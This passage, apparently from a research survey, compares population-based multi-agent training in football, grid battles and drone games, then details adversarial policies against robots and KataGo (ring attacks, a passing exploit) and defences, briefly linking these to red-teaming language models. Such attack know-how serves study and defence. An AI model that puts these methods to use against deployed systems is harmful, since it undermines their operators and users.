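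Training took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two graphics processors, whereas ROA-Star used 64 graphics processors per learner for 50 days. The results below include TrueSkill ratings, which estimate a player's strength from match results.

| Team | Win rate | Average goal difference | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | +2.27 | 45.2 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | +0.71 | 37.2 |
| Third place, 2022 JiDi competition | 43.0% | −0.02 | 35.0 |
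| WeKick | 26.8% | −0.47 | 30.9 |
| Built-in team, hard | 15.6% | −1.06 | 24.9 |

TiZero also completed a larger share of its passes than any other team and attempted 19 per match, compared with TiKick's seven. The 85% is an average over several opponents, apparently from a round robin that included two hand-written programs, so it does not show how TiZero did against its hardest opponent.

TiZero's rating rose quickly during the opening stage, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 45. This plateau does not necessarily mean that the team is near the best possible play. OpenAI Five also trained for a long time, yet Rerun easily surpassed it. TiZero's rating pool, like OpenAI Five's, consists largely of its own earlier versions, so the rating might miss a weakness they all share.

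It is also hard to say how much the population contributed. Lin and colleagues compared their two-step scheme with simpler kinds of self-play only in tic-tac-toe and a small version of Connect Four, where it learned faster and ended up stronger. In football, the graded difficulty levels or the joint update may have contributed as much to the gains. The published results also don't show whether TiZero or Xu and colleagues' team is stronger, because the researchers tested them against different sets of opponents.

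### From 3 to 16 a side

Exploitability is easier to measure in MAgent, a game in which two squads fight on a grid and every agent chooses among 21 actions. Xu and colleagues trained squads of three with seven methods, then trained attackers against each squad. Killing an enemy earns 10 points, and Fictitious Cross-Play had an estimated exploitability of 10.6 points. The other six methods ranged from 21.2 for fictitious self-play to 28.7 for plain self-play.

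The squads trained by plain self-play stayed at the edge of the map and never advanced. An agent that advances alone has to fight three enemies at once, so no agent can improve on this by itself, but the whole squad could attack together. PSRO's squads were aggressive and tended to overfit to one way of attacking. The squads from Fictitious Cross-Play waited and then attacked together, although against defensive opponents they sometimes waited until the game ended in a tie.

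Liu and colleagues compared S-PSRO, Team-PSRO and plain PSRO at different squad sizes. Plain PSRO trains a single joint policy for the whole squad. They then trained four kinds of attacking squads, which differed in how they learned to coordinate, against each result. The table gives the largest gain that any of the attackers made, averaged over three runs.

| Squads | Joint actions per squad | Plain PSRO | Team-PSRO | S-PSRO |
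|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 3 | 9,261 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 6 v 6 | 86 million | 13.4 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| 12 v 12 | $7 \times 10^{15}$ | 16.2 | 28.2 | 13.0 |
| 16 v 16 | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 26.9 | 25.4 | 13.4 |

Plain PSRO was the least exploitable method in the small battles and the most exploitable at 16 a side. At three a side there are 9,261 joint actions, so learning a joint policy is feasible, and it covers all of the squad's options. At 16 a side there are about $10^{21}$, and training can try only a tiny fraction of them. Updating teammates one at a time is worse at three a side, but its performance holds up much better as teams grow. The best learning algorithm therefore depends on team size, much as it depended on the choice of scenario in the StarCraft arena.

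The same group tested five-a-side football matches, with four learned players and a built-in goalkeeper. S-PSRO had a higher rating and a better goal difference than both Team-PSRO and a version with independent learners, and it was particularly good at passing. H-PSRO later beat Team-PSRO on the same measures.

For still larger teams, *Learning Large-scale Competitive Team Behaviors With Mean-field Interactions And Online Opponent Modeling* (2025) introduces MF-MAPPO. Each agent responds to the overall distribution of the two teams rather than to every individual, and the whole team shares one policy network, so training can extend to thousands of agents. This addresses team size, which is a separate problem from choosing training opponents.

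### What measured exploitability leaves out

The MAgent experiments show how loose a trained attacker's lower bound on exploitability can be. At 16 a side, the best attacker gained 13.4 points against S-PSRO. An attacking squad trained as a single joint policy lost 1.7 points, and one whose members shared a policy lost 10.2. True exploitability cannot be negative, so these two attackers had failed to find a weakness that the best one found. If they had been the only attackers tested, S-PSRO would have looked unexploitable. In all twelve combinations of method and squad size, the most successful attacker learned by updating its members in sequence, and a better learning method might find more.

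Exploitability estimates from different experiments are therefore not comparable. PSRO with equilibrium weights has an estimated exploitability of 22.5 in Xu and colleagues' three-a-side battles, while Liu and colleagues' plain PSRO has 2.4, but the two groups trained both their squads and their attackers differently.

Results against a few outside opponents can also mislead. The project website for *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* lists results from one set of StarCraft battles against separately trained squads. Team-PSRO won 95% against a squad trained with MAPPO, but only 20% and 10% against squads trained with MAT and HAPPO. H-PSRO won 100%, 59% and 85% against the same three.

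Xu and colleagues consider even a rough estimate of exploitability impossible in full-size football, so they tested their team against a set of unseen opponents instead. An accurate estimate may well be impossible, but Kurach and colleagues obtained a useful lower bound in 2019 by freezing one team and training another against it. The second team found a weakness worth almost twelve goals a match. The published tests of TiZero and of Xu and colleagues' team do not include a similar attack. The two teams' high win rates show that they are much stronger than earlier teams and do well against several different opponents, but not how they would fare against a team trained to beat them.

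## Drone volleyball: comparing training methods under realistic flight

*VolleyBots* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, playing volleyball with rackets fixed to their bodies. Its designers trained players with four methods, then stopped their training and trained a new opponent to beat each one. The drones also have to learn to fly, so a team can lose because it cannot stay in the air or pass, as well as because an opponent has learned its habits.

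### From drills to matches

Each drone's policy sets the thrust of its rotors directly, and every contact with the ball tilts the drone. In one-a-side games, a player must return the ball in a single hit, while teams of three or six may use up to three hits. A game is one rally, and a side loses by letting the ball land in its court, hitting it out or into the net, or crashing. A random side serves, so the game is symmetric.

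Xu and colleagues first tested teamwork without opponents. In a passing drill for two drones, MAPPO averaged 13.7 passes in a row and QMIX 0.09. QMIX chooses from a list of actions, and the researchers gave it only two settings for each continuous control, probably too few for flying. In another drill, one drone lifts the ball for a second drone to smash. When the drones were rewarded only for completing the task and penalized for errors, none of the five algorithms scored above 0.25 out of 1. The first drone typically hit the ball, but not towards its partner. Extra rewards, including one for hitting the ball in the right direction, raised MAPPO's score to 0.99.

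### Four methods and a trained attacker

The matches compare self-play, fictitious self-play and two variants of PSRO, one that weights stored opponents equally and one that uses the equilibrium weights. Each method had a budget of a billion simulation steps. Fictitious self-play starts each round from its previous policy, whereas both PSRO variants start from an untrained one.

To estimate exploitability, Xu and colleagues froze the strategy each method produced and trained an attacker against it for 5,000 updates, with 2,048 games running at once. The attacker began as a copy of the latest policy from fictitious self-play, so it could already fly and hit the ball. Exploitability is the attacker's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. The average win rates come from 1,000 games between each pair of methods.

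| Method | 1 v 1: exploitability | 1 v 1: average win rate | 3 v 3: exploitability | 3 v 3: average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 48.6 | 55% | 25.8 | 59% |
| Fictitious self-play | 30.4 | 63% | 38.9 | 52% |
| PSRO, equal weights | 18.5 | 35% | 49.5 | 28% |
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 10.7 | 47% | 35.8 | 61% |

In one-a-side games, the self-play policy won 55% of its games against the other three methods but lost about 98.6% of its games to the attacker. The PSRO policy with equilibrium weights won less than half its games against the other methods, but the attacker beat it only about 61% of the time.

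The ranking of the methods changed with team size. In one-a-side games, both PSRO variants were less exploitable than both kinds of self-play. With three a side, self-play was the least exploitable and PSRO with equal weights the most. A likely reason is that PSRO starts training from scratch each round, and a team of three has more to relearn than a single player. Xu and colleagues found that fictitious self-play completed more rounds than PSRO within the same budget.

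Self-play's low figure at three a side is less reliable than the others, however, because the researchers trained a new attacker against that team only for rallies. For serves, they used the fictitious self-play team without further training, then averaged the two win rates. An attacker trained for both might have won more than 76% of its games.

The cross-play results also favour self-play at three a side. Xu and colleagues report that always choosing the self-play team is the equilibrium among the four methods, so it at least matched each of the others head to head. PSRO with equilibrium weights had a slightly higher average only because it won more games against the weaker teams.

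Xu and colleagues also report Elo ratings, which are less reliable here than win rates. In one-on-one games, PSRO with equilibrium weights ranks first by Elo and fictitious self-play ranks third, although PSRO won 47% of its games and fictitious self-play won 63%. All four methods played the same number of games against the same opponents, so the Elo and win-rate rankings should agree. The mismatch probably comes from a setting that lets one win between equally rated players move a rating by 84 points, so the final ratings depend heavily on the last few games.

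The six-a-side task has no exploitability or cross-play figures because none of the methods learned to play it. The serving drone sometimes hit the ball but could not get it into the opponent's court.

### Hand-written tactics beat self-play

In three-a-side games, the trained teams learned to serve but not to set up an attack. Xu and colleagues therefore trained separate policies to hover, serve, pass, set and attack, and wrote simple rules by hand to decide which drone used which skill. The back drone passes to the front-left drone, which sets the ball for the front-right drone to attack. The attacker aims left or right with equal probability, as in matching pennies.

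This rule-based team beat the self-play team in 69.5% of 1,000 games. It had not trained against that team, so it probably won by playing better volleyball rather than by exploiting a particular habit. Exploitability scores cannot distinguish these two causes, because an attacker gains from an opponent that passes badly just as it gains from one that always aims left. Testing the attacker against other teams can distinguish them. If it beats those teams too, it is probably a better player, but if it beats only the team it trained against, as the football agent B did, it has specialised.

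The six-a-side teams could not serve, so their choice of training opponents did not yet matter, and a larger population would probably not help.

### Hierarchical co-self-play

In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers replaced the hand-written tactics with learned ones. Training has three stages:

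1. Single drones learn seven skills: serve, receive, pass, set, attack, hover and go to a position. Each skill trains from the situations that the previous one produces, so the attacker practises on balls that the setting policy has actually delivered.
2. The skills stay frozen while one network learns the team's strategy by PSRO with equilibrium weights, up to a population of five. The network sees all six drones and the ball. It gives new commands only when a drone hits the ball or the ball crosses the net.
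3. Strategy and skills train together against the frozen team from the second stage. Improved skills join the pool, and a new strategy network then learns from scratch to use the larger pool.

The second stage makes the team's problem much smaller. The strategy network chooses among six, three and four options for the three drones, which gives 72 joint commands, and it acts a few times per rally. The network is close to the single coordinator of game theory, although it draws each drone's command separately.

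In the third stage, the researchers first tried improving all the skills at once, and the team won almost none of its games. When they improved one skill at a time, the resulting teams won more than half. The opposing team was frozen in both cases, so the non-stationarity came from the learning team, where each skill had to work with others that were also changing.

The finished team won an average of 82.9% of its games against five baselines. It won 71% against the strongest, the rule-based team, so it averaged about 86% against the other four, which are the methods in the table above. It also beat the second-stage team 71.5% of the time, but it had trained against a frozen team from that stage, so this result by itself might reflect specialisation against that team.

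Zhang and colleagues therefore built a more varied opponent from ten teams trained in separate runs, weighted by the equilibrium of their results. The second-stage team won 31.4% of its games against this mixture and the third-stage team won 47.6%, so the gain was not limited to one opponent. However, three of the ten teams were third-stage teams, and the equilibrium gave weight to only three teams in all. A score near 50% may therefore show little more than an even match between third-stage teams. The researchers did not report training an attacker against the finished team, so its exploitability is unknown.

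Joint training also led the drones to switch between passing and attacking roles and to take up specialised formations. Every attack had previously used three touches, but after the third stage the setter sometimes sent the ball straight over the net on the second. Nobody had designed a reward for this move, which human players call a dump. When the setter used it, the strategy network commanded the drone that would have attacked to hover instead.

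Neither group has played a match with real drones. Xu and colleagues transferred one policy, which keeps a ball bouncing on a drone's racket, from simulation to a real quadrotor without further training. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a serving policy and a bouncing policy, and the latter achieved 29 bounces in a row. A motion-capture system tracked the ball, so the drones did not have to detect it themselves.

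### One drone chasing another

Pursuit is simpler to fly, and researchers have taken it further on real hardware. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026), a drone with a net learned to catch another drone that was learning to escape. The pursuer's rewards rose, collapsed when the evader learned to fly well, and recovered when the pursuer found a new way to catch it. This happened several times before the reward curves levelled off. Gavin and colleagues suggest the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium, but level curves are weak evidence of that, as the collapse in *Territory Paint Wars* showed.

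*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a learner forgets while its opponent keeps changing. A pursuer drone tries to keep an evader drone within three metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, and the evader tries to get out of view. Tang and colleagues trained both drones by self-play, then tested saved pursuers against one frozen evader from a third of the way through training. The pursuers saved at that same point kept the evader in view 73% of the time in one run and 71% in another, but the final pursuers managed only 54% and 43%. Against their current training partners, the final pursuers scored 91% and 79%, so they appeared to be doing well.

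The same experiment compared self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised sampling, which is AlphaStar's way of choosing stored opponents. Each role received the same number of samples, about 3.9 billion. The stored-opponent methods needed twice as many simulated games to collect them, because only one side learns in each game.

Self-play did best on average in both roles against the learned opponents from all three methods. Prioritised sampling had the best pursuers against evaders from the two methods that use stored opponents. Against evaders trained by fictitious self-play, for example, its pursuers kept the target in view 77% of the time, compared with 70% for fictitious self-play and 68% for self-play. With only two training runs per method, differences this small could be due to chance.

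Evaders trained by self-play did worst against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12% of the time, compared with 6% for evaders trained by fictitious self-play and 5% for those trained by prioritised sampling. Earlier in training, the same pursuer had kept the self-play evaders in view only 4% of the time, so they had lost some of their skill at evading it.

Tang and colleagues also flew one pair of self-play policies on two real quadrotors for ten flights, with no crashes. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64% of the time, the same as in simulation, although the real results varied more between flights. Both policies were frozen, so the flights tested whether they transfer to real drones, not how they cope with an adapting opponent.

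### Three nets against one evader

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) extends the chase to a team. Three drones carrying nets have ten seconds to catch one evader that can manoeuvre as well as they can. Gavin and Bronz trained pursuers against a scripted evader, the latest version of a learning evader, or a mixture of evaders. In the mixture, half the games are against the latest evader and half against stored ones, of which the hardest appear most often. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 simulated games in which the pursuers made a catch without crashing.

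| Pursuers' training opponent | Scripted evader | Evader trained against a script | Evader trained by self-play | Evader trained against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Latest evader | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Mixture of latest and stored evaders | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The last column favours the bottom row, because those pursuers had trained alongside that kind of evader, so the other columns are more informative. Pursuers trained against the mixture caught the scripted evader 88.1% of the time, while pursuers trained only against that evader caught it 65.2% of the time. Training against varied opponents therefore seems to have made pursuers better at flying and catching in general, as well as harder to surprise.

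The script-trained pursuers also show that an unfamiliar opponent can make a team crash. They almost never caught the strongest evader, but it survived the full ten seconds in only 11.9% of games. A pursuer crashed in 84.3% of games against this evader, compared with 11.9% against the scripted one. The strongest evader's sharper turns probably drew the pursuers into manoeuvres they had never practised, so a high crash rate does not prove that a team never learned to fly.

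Stored opponents helped far more here than in AgilePE. A plausible reason is that Gavin and Bronz's pursuers still spent half their games against the latest evader, whereas AgilePE's prioritised method drew every opponent from a small stored pool. The sample budget is an unlikely explanation, since Gavin and Bronz used 5 billion steps per side, although they do not give a separate figure for the comparison teams. The games also differ in team size and in how they define success, and Gavin and Bronz tested their pursuers only in simulation.

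## Go programs attacked by opponents trained to beat them

Go has no teams, hidden information or simultaneous moves, which removes several reasons a fixed strategy might fail. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of it wins. The second player receives a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out draws, so one colour must win under perfect play. Perfect play therefore needs neither randomness nor secrecy. The best programs are far stronger than any human, but none plays perfectly. If one of them loses to an opponent trained to beat it, it must be making mistakes that ordinary opponents do not exploit.

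### Robots that win by lying down

Researchers found this kind of weakness in simulated robots before they looked for it in Go. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, to play penalty shoot-outs, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues kept one robot's policy fixed and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the robot's own training. The attacker could observe the robot's actions but not the inside of its network.

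In the blocking game, a normal blocker won 47% of its games and the attacker won 86%, although the attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without contact. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the attacker in 99% of games, but a normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games.

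The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This beat one wrestler with a frozen policy 88% of the time, but against two others it did worse than normal opponents did.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in the blocking game to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner up. The extra training also made the runner worse against a normal blocker. A runner trained further against only the attacker could no longer beat a normal blocker, and one trained against both lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, about ten percentage points more than before.

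These robots were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and above about 128 visits it is stronger than any human.

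Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against it as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a random network, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches, the attacker uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It may query the network on any position but cannot read the weights inside.
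3. The first opponents are early versions of KataGo that do not search. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against the version without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

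Researchers repeated the attack against the patched program and got a much more effective attacker. It also beat the original KataGo, as the table shows. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Deeper search is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move every time. Go is symmetric if the players swap colours equally often, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points, about the same as the figure for OpenAI Five against Rerun.

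Training this second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work for one graphics processor of a standard type. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used about 14% as much computation. The difference in training games was larger, with about one million for the attacker and 57 million for KataGo. The attacker's games took more computation because KataGo was searching deeply in many of them. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with half the computation, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

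Training KataGo again from scratch would produce an equal opponent, which would win about half its games against the original. The attacker won nearly all of its games against KataGo, and training it took a small fraction of the compute that retraining KataGo would need.

### Rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It has many chances to save the ring with simple moves that a person with a few months of experience might find.

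The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed in one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score or the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play gives a program little practice with them.

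The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server, where it played over 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this kind of cycle, because an opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not reveal a specific weakness. Rerun's wins over OpenAI Five did not show whether Rerun was better at everything, but the Go attacker was clearly not better than KataGo at everything.

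The triangle also doesn't fit well with the spinning-top picture, in which strong strategies reliably beat weak ones. The attacker is a real example of a strategy like the made-up F, which lost to everyone except the best player.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the same server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other top programs.

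Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A weakness can therefore go unexploited through years of public use, far longer than OpenAI Five's four days of public play, and still be easy to exploit once found.

### Three defences and new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. They judged each defence by whether it stopped both the old attacker and a newly trained one.

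KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By the end of 2023, the original attacker never won, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat KataGo. Some used differently shaped rings. Another got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then relied on a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The developers added positions from these attacks to the training, and by May 2024 the attacks had almost stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which beat the May version.

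The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, a copy of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved copy. Each copy learned to beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. For the third defence, the researchers tested whether KataGo's convolutional network made rings hard to recognise, because it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

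The table shows how often attackers beat each defended program. The last column compares the training compute of the new attacker, including earlier versions it built on, with that of the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Older attackers | New attacker, 4,096 visits | New attacker, 65,536 visits | Cost of new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
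| KataGo, May 2024 | 0–3% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | A few per cent | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | not given | 78% | 467% |

The 9% for the May 2024 attacker includes the compute used to train the earlier attacker it started from. The last step took only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total.

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, so it is weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would need. The result does show that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The original attacker won a few games against the transformer without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never learn to judge rings. They also report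 that ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer networks, resisted ring attacks better than a similar convolutional program but was still vulnerable.

### What patching achieved

A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker would always find another. The results fall between the two. Apart from the trick with the two stones, every effective attack used rings, so the defended programs had largely one kind of weakness. But small changes to the stones inside the ring were enough to get past a defence. A person who can defend against one of these rings can defend against almost all of them, whereas training on examples seems to have taught the programs to handle particular rings.

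The defences did make attacks harder. Two more attackers, trained without access to the arms race's intermediate programs, won 81% and 91% of games against the arms race's final program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by then, but that doesn't prove the program is safe, because the original KataGo attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before improving abruptly. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to reproduce one of the newer ring attacks by hand, though another worked on his third try.

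A comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the study, suggests that some of the new attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. This fits the attacks that weaken when the program searches more, including the trick with the two stones. It explains the rings less well. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning when Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%.

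Training the program to resist attacks also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the program that had gone through all nine rounds of this training.

### Would a program that keeps learning be safer?

These attacks require about a million games against an opponent that never changes, and one objection is that few real opponents would allow this. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. An attacker may also be able to practise elsewhere. Pelrine learned the ring attack from games against one program and used it on others, and anyone can download KataGo and practise in private.

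Some attacks fail when the opponent changes. Wang and colleagues found that as their first attacker got better at beating the latest KataGo, its win rate against an earlier version fell to about 22%. The two-stone attacker won no games against the 2022 KataGo or the transformer. Ring attacks carry over to other versions much better. The last attacker from the arms race won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against.

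Tseng and colleagues also trained one attacker while KataGo was still improving. Over several months, they regularly replaced the attacker's opponent with the newest release, and the attacker kept up, reaching the 65% win rate in the first row of the table. But KataGo was not yet learning from this attacker's games. Once the developers added positions from those games to KataGo's training, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%.

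So the outcome probably depends on whether the program learns from the attack, and how quickly. In the arms race, the nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Correcting a known weakness took far less compute than finding the next one. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the balance favours the attacker, since every defended program lost to a new attack. Both can be true because the attackers always trained last, against a program that could no longer respond. A program that kept learning could respond, but it would have to lose some games first, and the next attacker could start from the previous one's skills. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such a defence but did not test it.

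In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), automated agents kept revising both the programs that attack a robot and the programs that defend it. The attacks included false sensor readings and injected motor commands. A humanoid robot completed its mission in all 16 tests without an attack, in 10 of 40 with an attack and no defence, and in 25 of 120 with both. The defences rescued 11 of the 90 missions that the attack alone would have stopped. In the other 30, the attack alone had been harmless, but the robot still failed 16 times, so some defences may have done damage themselves.

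*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots to keep moving under attack, reports that training an attacker and a defender together can also produce a weak attacker, which the defender then overfits to. Similarly, in the Go arms race, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against programs that searched even a little, so the next program had less to learn from them.

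Developers of language models face the same difficulty. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an automated attacker by self-play, warns that models quickly overfit to fixed sets of attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against varied attacks "a standard but flawed defense", but notes that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attacker needs.

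Tseng and colleagues propose two ways to search for a Go program's weaknesses before it is frozen. One is to generate attacks with less computation, so that the program can train against many more of them. The other is to use population methods such as PSRO, which might find the rings during training.

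## Teams that identify the opponent's strategy during play

The Go programs that lost to trained attackers could not change during a game or between games. A team can instead identify its opponent's strategy and respond to it during the match. It still trains beforehand, but it learns a set of responses and how to choose among them rather than one way of playing.

A team that identifies its opponent's strategy during play still plays a fixed strategy, as the rock-paper-scissors program Greenberg does, because its rule for turning past observations into actions does not change from match to match. In a symmetric game, it therefore cannot guarantee more than an even result. But it can win more often against opponents that play imperfectly, provided that different opponents require different responses.

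### Two scripts and a wounded marine

The two targeting rules tested in SMAC-HARD call for opposite moves from a wounded marine: back if the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, forward if it shoots at the weakest. Suppose that under the "nearest" script 80% of shots hit the nearest marine, and that under the "weakest" script 30% do, because the nearest marine is sometimes also the weakest. Let $b$ be the team's belief that it faces the "nearest" script. Bayes' rule updates the odds after each shot:

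$$\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{P(\text{shot} \mid \text{nearest})}{P(\text{shot} \mid \text{weakest})}.$$

Each shot at the nearest marine multiplies the odds that the opponent favors the nearest marine by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each shot at any other marine multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the team starts at even odds, three shots at the nearest marine raise its belief to 95%, and the wounded marine should step back.

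If the enemy changes scripts in mid-battle, the team takes longer to correct its belief the more evidence it has already collected. After ten shots, eight of them at the nearest marine, the odds are 209 to 1 in favor of the original script. If the enemy then switches, it takes about nine more shots on average for the odds to return to even, and until then the wounded marine keeps making the wrong move. If the switch comes after 50 shots in the same proportion, it takes about 46 more.

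The team can fix this by allowing for a change of script. If it assumes a 5% chance of a change before each shot, it first replaces $b$ with $0.95b + 0.05(1-b)$. Its belief then never exceeds 95% before a shot, and three shots in a row at other marines always bring it below half. However, the team is never quite certain and sometimes reacts to chance. Even if the script stays "nearest", any given three shots all go to other marines 0.8% of the time.

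### Detecting a switch from prediction errors

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use a running error instead of a belief. Their method, OPS-DeMo, starts with a bank of policies that the other agent might follow and a trained answer to each. Whenever the other agent acts, the method updates an error for every policy in the bank:

1. If the policy gives the observed action probability $p$, the new error is $1-p$.
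2. The method subtracts an allowance $d$, since even the right policy produces some errors when it acts at random.
3. It adds the result to the running error, which it keeps between zero and a threshold.
4. If the currently assumed policy reaches the threshold, the method switches to the policy with the lowest running error and halves that error, so that it does not switch again at once.

The allowance lies between two expected errors. With $n$ possible actions, these are the error if the agent follows the policy and the error if it does something unknown:

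$$d = \alpha \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The marine example has two outcomes, and $\alpha = 0.9$ gives an allowance of 0.338. While the enemy follows the "nearest" script, that script's running error drifts down by 0.018 per shot and mostly stays low. After the enemy switches scripts, the error rises by about 0.28 per shot, so a threshold of 2 detects the change in about seven shots. But the downward drift is so weak that chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly every 100 to 200 shots. Raising $\alpha$ speeds up detection but makes false alarms more frequent.

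Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a grid game where two predators must catch two prey. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and its partner had to chase the other prey. With OPS-DeMo, the partner earned an average of 90.0 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 18.8. A partner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alongside the switching predator averaged 60.1, with a standard deviation of 53.0.

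Identification is easy here because the agent that switches is a teammate with no reason to hide its plans, and it has only two policies, both in the bank. Episodes last at most 40 steps, so most contain no switch. The ordinary partner acted only on the current state, with no memory of the other predator's recent moves, so the results do not show how OPS-DeMo would compare with a learner that has memory.

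### SLICR: when knowing the enemy helps

A bank cannot contain every enemy team. *SLICR* therefore trains a network to compress what each agent has seen and done into 32 numbers that describe the opponents. During training, other networks use those numbers to reconstruct what the opponents see and do, and to predict their next five actions. In a match, only the compressing network runs, and the agent's policy uses its summary as an extra input. LIAM, a 2021 method by Georgios Papoudakis, Filippos Christianos and Stefano Albrecht, worked similarly but did not predict future actions.

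SLICR's designers state the goal in a logic that distinguishes having one strategy that works against every opponent from having, for each opponent, a strategy that works against it. In their example, a ship must reach the far side of a three-by-three grid by going around either the left or the right while a pirate tries to intercept it. Any single plan fails because the pirate can wait on that route, but for each pirate strategy in the example some route is safe. Even when a safe route exists, the ship may not be able to identify it. It sees only its own square, so nothing it observes on the way would reveal where the pirate is.

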